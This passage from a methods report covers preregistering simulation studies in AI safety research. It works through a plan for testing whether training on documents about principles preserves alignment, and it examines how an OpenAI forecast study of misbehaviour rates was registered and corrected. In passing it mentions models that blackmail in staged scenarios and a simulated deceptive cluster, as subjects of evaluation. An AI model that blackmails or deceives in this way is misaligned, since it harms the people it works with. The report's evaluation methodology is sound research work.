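- **Aims**: what the study should find out. A study might show that a method can work at all, or try to find the conditions that break it.
- **Data-generating mechanisms**: how the program produces its data, including which settings vary and over what range.
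- **Estimands**: the exact quantities that the study tries to determine.
- **Methods**: the procedures that the study compares.
- **Performance measures**: the statistics that summarise how well each procedure did.

Siepe and colleagues turned this into a form that researchers can fill in and register. In the *ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies* (2024), researchers also state whether anyone on the team has already run related simulations, how they chose the number of runs, how they will handle failed runs, and what size of difference they will treat as relevant.

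The scheme was designed for statistical methods, but it also suits the claim about repeated retraining from the start of this report, that models which first train on documents about their principles keep more of their alignment. Here is how a researcher might fill it in for a small trained network (the figures are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether training on documents about principles, before training on examples, reduces misbehaviour after ten rounds of harmless retraining |
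| Data-generating mechanism | A model with 4 billion parameters; ten customer data sets per run, drawn at random from a fixed pool of 40; either 1,000 or 10,000 examples from each; a new seed for every run |
| Estimand | The difference between recipes in average misbehaviour after round ten, with the larger data sets as the main result |
| Methods | Documents about principles, then examples; irrelevant documents of the same length, then examples; examples only |
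| Performance measure | The share of 200 staged scenarios, fixed in advance, in which a model misbehaves; each training run counts as one observation |

She still has to choose the number of runs. In a few pilot runs, misbehaviour varied between networks with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and she decides that a difference of 5 points would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, the usual approximation is 16 × (6/5)², or about 23 runs of each recipe, which she rounds up to 24. With three recipes and two data set sizes, the study needs 144 runs. She reports the pilot runs but leaves them out of the results.

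The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. Retraining sometimes ruins a model, and a model that writes gibberish would count as well behaved because it doesn't blackmail anyone. The researcher therefore registers a minimum score on a test of general ability. She reports how many models from each recipe score below it, and draws no conclusion if more than a tenth of any recipe's models do.

Finally, she writes down that she will conclude the documents about principles help only if the recipe that uses them beats both of the others and the 95% interval for each difference excludes zero.

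Without this plan, she could have made the same three kinds of change that made AINET look good, by trying different customer data until her favourite recipe won, dropping the comparison with irrelevant documents, and reporting only one size of data set. The comparison with irrelevant documents matters most, for the same reason as the comparison with the elastic net did. In de la Fuente and Conmy's boxing experiment, a sentence with no connection to boxes had a large effect, so if a recipe beats only the version without documents, its advantage may have nothing to do with what the documents say.

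Researchers can still change the plan. Siepe and colleagues increased the number of runs in their own registered example because the original number would have given too little precision in the worst case. They disclosed the change and their reason, so readers can judge whether it could have favoured one of the methods.

### Registering an analysis or a forecast

This plan fixes how the researcher will analyse her simulation's output, but she could follow it perfectly and still learn nothing about a company's large model. If 4-billion-parameter models respond to documents differently from large ones, all 144 runs will share that fault, and no analysis of them will reveal it.

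Registering analyses in advance doesn't test a simulation's assumptions, and this is easier to see in a rule-based simulation. If Eicher had registered all 18 of his comparisons, readers would know that he hadn't picked the scenarios with the best results, but they would have no more evidence about whether real testers improve as his program assumes.

To expose a wrong simulation, a researcher has to register a forecast about the target system that later results could contradict. For the retraining study, the forecast might be that after ten rounds of real customer retraining, the company's large model will misbehave at least 5 points less often if its training included the documents than if it didn't. The researcher has to specify the model, the measurement, the date and what result would count as a miss.

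A forecast can also be too easy to get right. If misbehaviour rarely changes between versions of a model, a forecast of "about the same as last time" will usually be correct, so a simulation that agrees with it provides little evidence of its own predictive value. The researcher should therefore register a simple forecast to compare with the simulation's, along with the rule for deciding which did better.

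Some AI safety researchers preregistered parts of their work in 2026. Examples include de la Fuente and Conmy's attempt to repair a damaged model and the *Narration-of-Thought* rerun of the blackmail scenario. Both registrations concerned models that the researchers tested themselves. A prediction about such a model can turn out wrong, because nobody programmed the result, but neither registration included a forecast of what a model would do in public use.

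### What OpenAI froze, and when

OpenAI's study of replay registered forecasts in advance. Williams and colleagues report that they filed the first version of their plan on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, with the Open Science Framework (OSF), an online service where researchers can store dated plans. It contained a predicted rate for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It also fixed the hypotheses, the scoring rule, the statistical tests, and the period for measuring the real rates, from 7 to 21 days after release.

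After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and produced new forecasts. They registered these on 20 April and left the rest of the plan unchanged. They say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

After looking, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. A programming error had made the forecasts from the difficult prompts worse than they should have been, and a copying error in the registered file had put GPT-5.2's real rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

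This table shows how each step changed the two main comparisons. The figures are replay's average score minus its rival's, in units of 0.00001, and a negative figure means that replay did better:

| Version of the forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | +4.8 (p = 0.64) | −5.8 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the real rates | −7.8 (p = 0.20) | −9.2 (p = 0.006) |
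| Corrected after they saw them | +3.2 (p = 0.66) | −6.1 (p = 0.047) |

The copying error accounts for nearly all of the change from −7.8 to +3.2. Under the study's scoring formula, the wrong figure made the assumption of no change look worse by about 0.0022 for fabricated facts. Averaged over 20 categories, that is 11 of the table's units. Registration didn't prevent the error, but it left a record of it. If the researchers had published only one version, readers couldn't have seen how easily the comparison changes direction.

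If the researchers' account is accurate, they couldn't have adjusted the simulation to match the real rates, so the forecasts from the April update are a fair test of the improved method. They don't show what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-5.4, because only the March forecasts were available for that decision. Those forecasts did slightly worse than assuming no change and weren't significantly better than the difficult prompts.

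The delay also weakens the guarantee that the forecasters hadn't seen the real rates. On 6 March those rates didn't exist yet. By 20 April the measurement period was over and the company that made the forecasts had the data. The registration date proves when the forecasts existed, but readers have to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the data. Even without looking, people at the company might have heard complaints about the new model. Nothing suggests that this influenced the update, and the researchers call the revised forecasts "outcome-blinded" rather than fully made before release. A developer could avoid this doubt by using the score of its release-day forecasts as the main result and reporting any later version as an extra.

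### Room to explore

Many modellers would object that they don't know what to predict until they have played with the model. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, could hardly have registered useful hypotheses about value lock-in before working out how their equations behaved. The template's designers largely agree. In *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*, an interview from the Center for Open Science, which offers the form on OSF, they accept that early feasibility studies of new ideas may not need registration. *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that preregistration tends to benefit studies of mature methods more than studies of new ones.

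Exploration does no harm if the author labels it. She can try whatever she likes, then register a final version and run it with new seeds. Unlike someone with a single historical data set, she can generate new data to test an idea she got from the old data.

If a researcher kept staged scenarios because they produced the behavior she was looking for, the final test needs new scenarios as well as new seeds. Lynch and colleagues, for example, could have followed their search for failures with a preregistered round on scenarios they hadn't yet tried.

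*The Objective of Preregistration* argues that even exploratory work can benefit from a plan, contrary to the common view that registration is only for testing fixed hypotheses. Siepe and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a reason that fits simulations well: registration shows readers which conditions the author considered and why. A plan could therefore list 40 settings that the author promises to run and report, without stating a hypothesis.

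If a simulation takes little compute, its author can vary nearly all of its settings. A program with 12 adjustable settings and three values for each has 531,441 possible combinations. Running 1,000 of them at random would show how often a finding holds. If it held in 900, readers could stop worrying that the author had found one lucky combination. But the 90% would depend on the ranges chosen for the settings, so the author should register those ranges before the runs. The runs also can't test an assumption that every combination shares. For both reasons, 90% wouldn't be the probability that the finding is true of real AI systems.

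Registration would not ensure that studies agree, either. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that when results depend on small details of design, researchers have an incentive to register designs that differ from published ones, which can produce careful studies that contradict each other. Staged scenarios seem vulnerable to this because small changes to a story can alter a model's behaviour. A partial remedy, suggested by Siepe and colleagues' 2024 article, is to combine the conditions and methods of several earlier studies in a single large one.

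### When nobody else can see the runs

A researcher determined to cheat could run the simulation in private, find the result she wants, and then register a plan to look for it. Pawel and colleagues concede that requiring registration can't prevent this. They also say that nobody knows whether registered plans will improve simulation studies the way they seem to have improved research in other fields.

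The template suggests tying the random seed to a future event, such as a lottery draw. The researcher registers her plan and code on Monday, and Saturday's winning numbers become the seed. Anyone can then rerun the code with that seed and check the published figures. Using the draw stops her from choosing a lucky seed, which matters when she can do only three training runs. It helps little in a simulation with 10,000 runs per setting, because the average will be almost the same with any seed and she could have learned it in advance. Publishing the code is a better safeguard for such simulations, because readers can try settings that the author left out or compare the settings with the claims, as Eicher's parameter files let them do for his deceptive cluster.

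A researcher can also make it harder to fool herself by hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is ready, as Pawel and colleagues suggest. In the retraining study, a colleague could label the recipes X, Y and Z. The researcher would then decide how to treat ruined models and ambiguous replies without knowing which recipe benefits.

Much of this fails when the data are private. OpenAI can't publish its users' conversations, so outsiders can't repeat its forecasts however much code it shares. It could give its forecasts and a locked copy of the simulation to an outside evaluator before release. The evaluator would afterwards sample real conversations and run the grader on them. OpenAI would see the real rates only when the evaluator published them. OpenAI would also have to give the evaluator every forecast it made, since a company that files several contradictory forecasts can later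 point to whichever came true.
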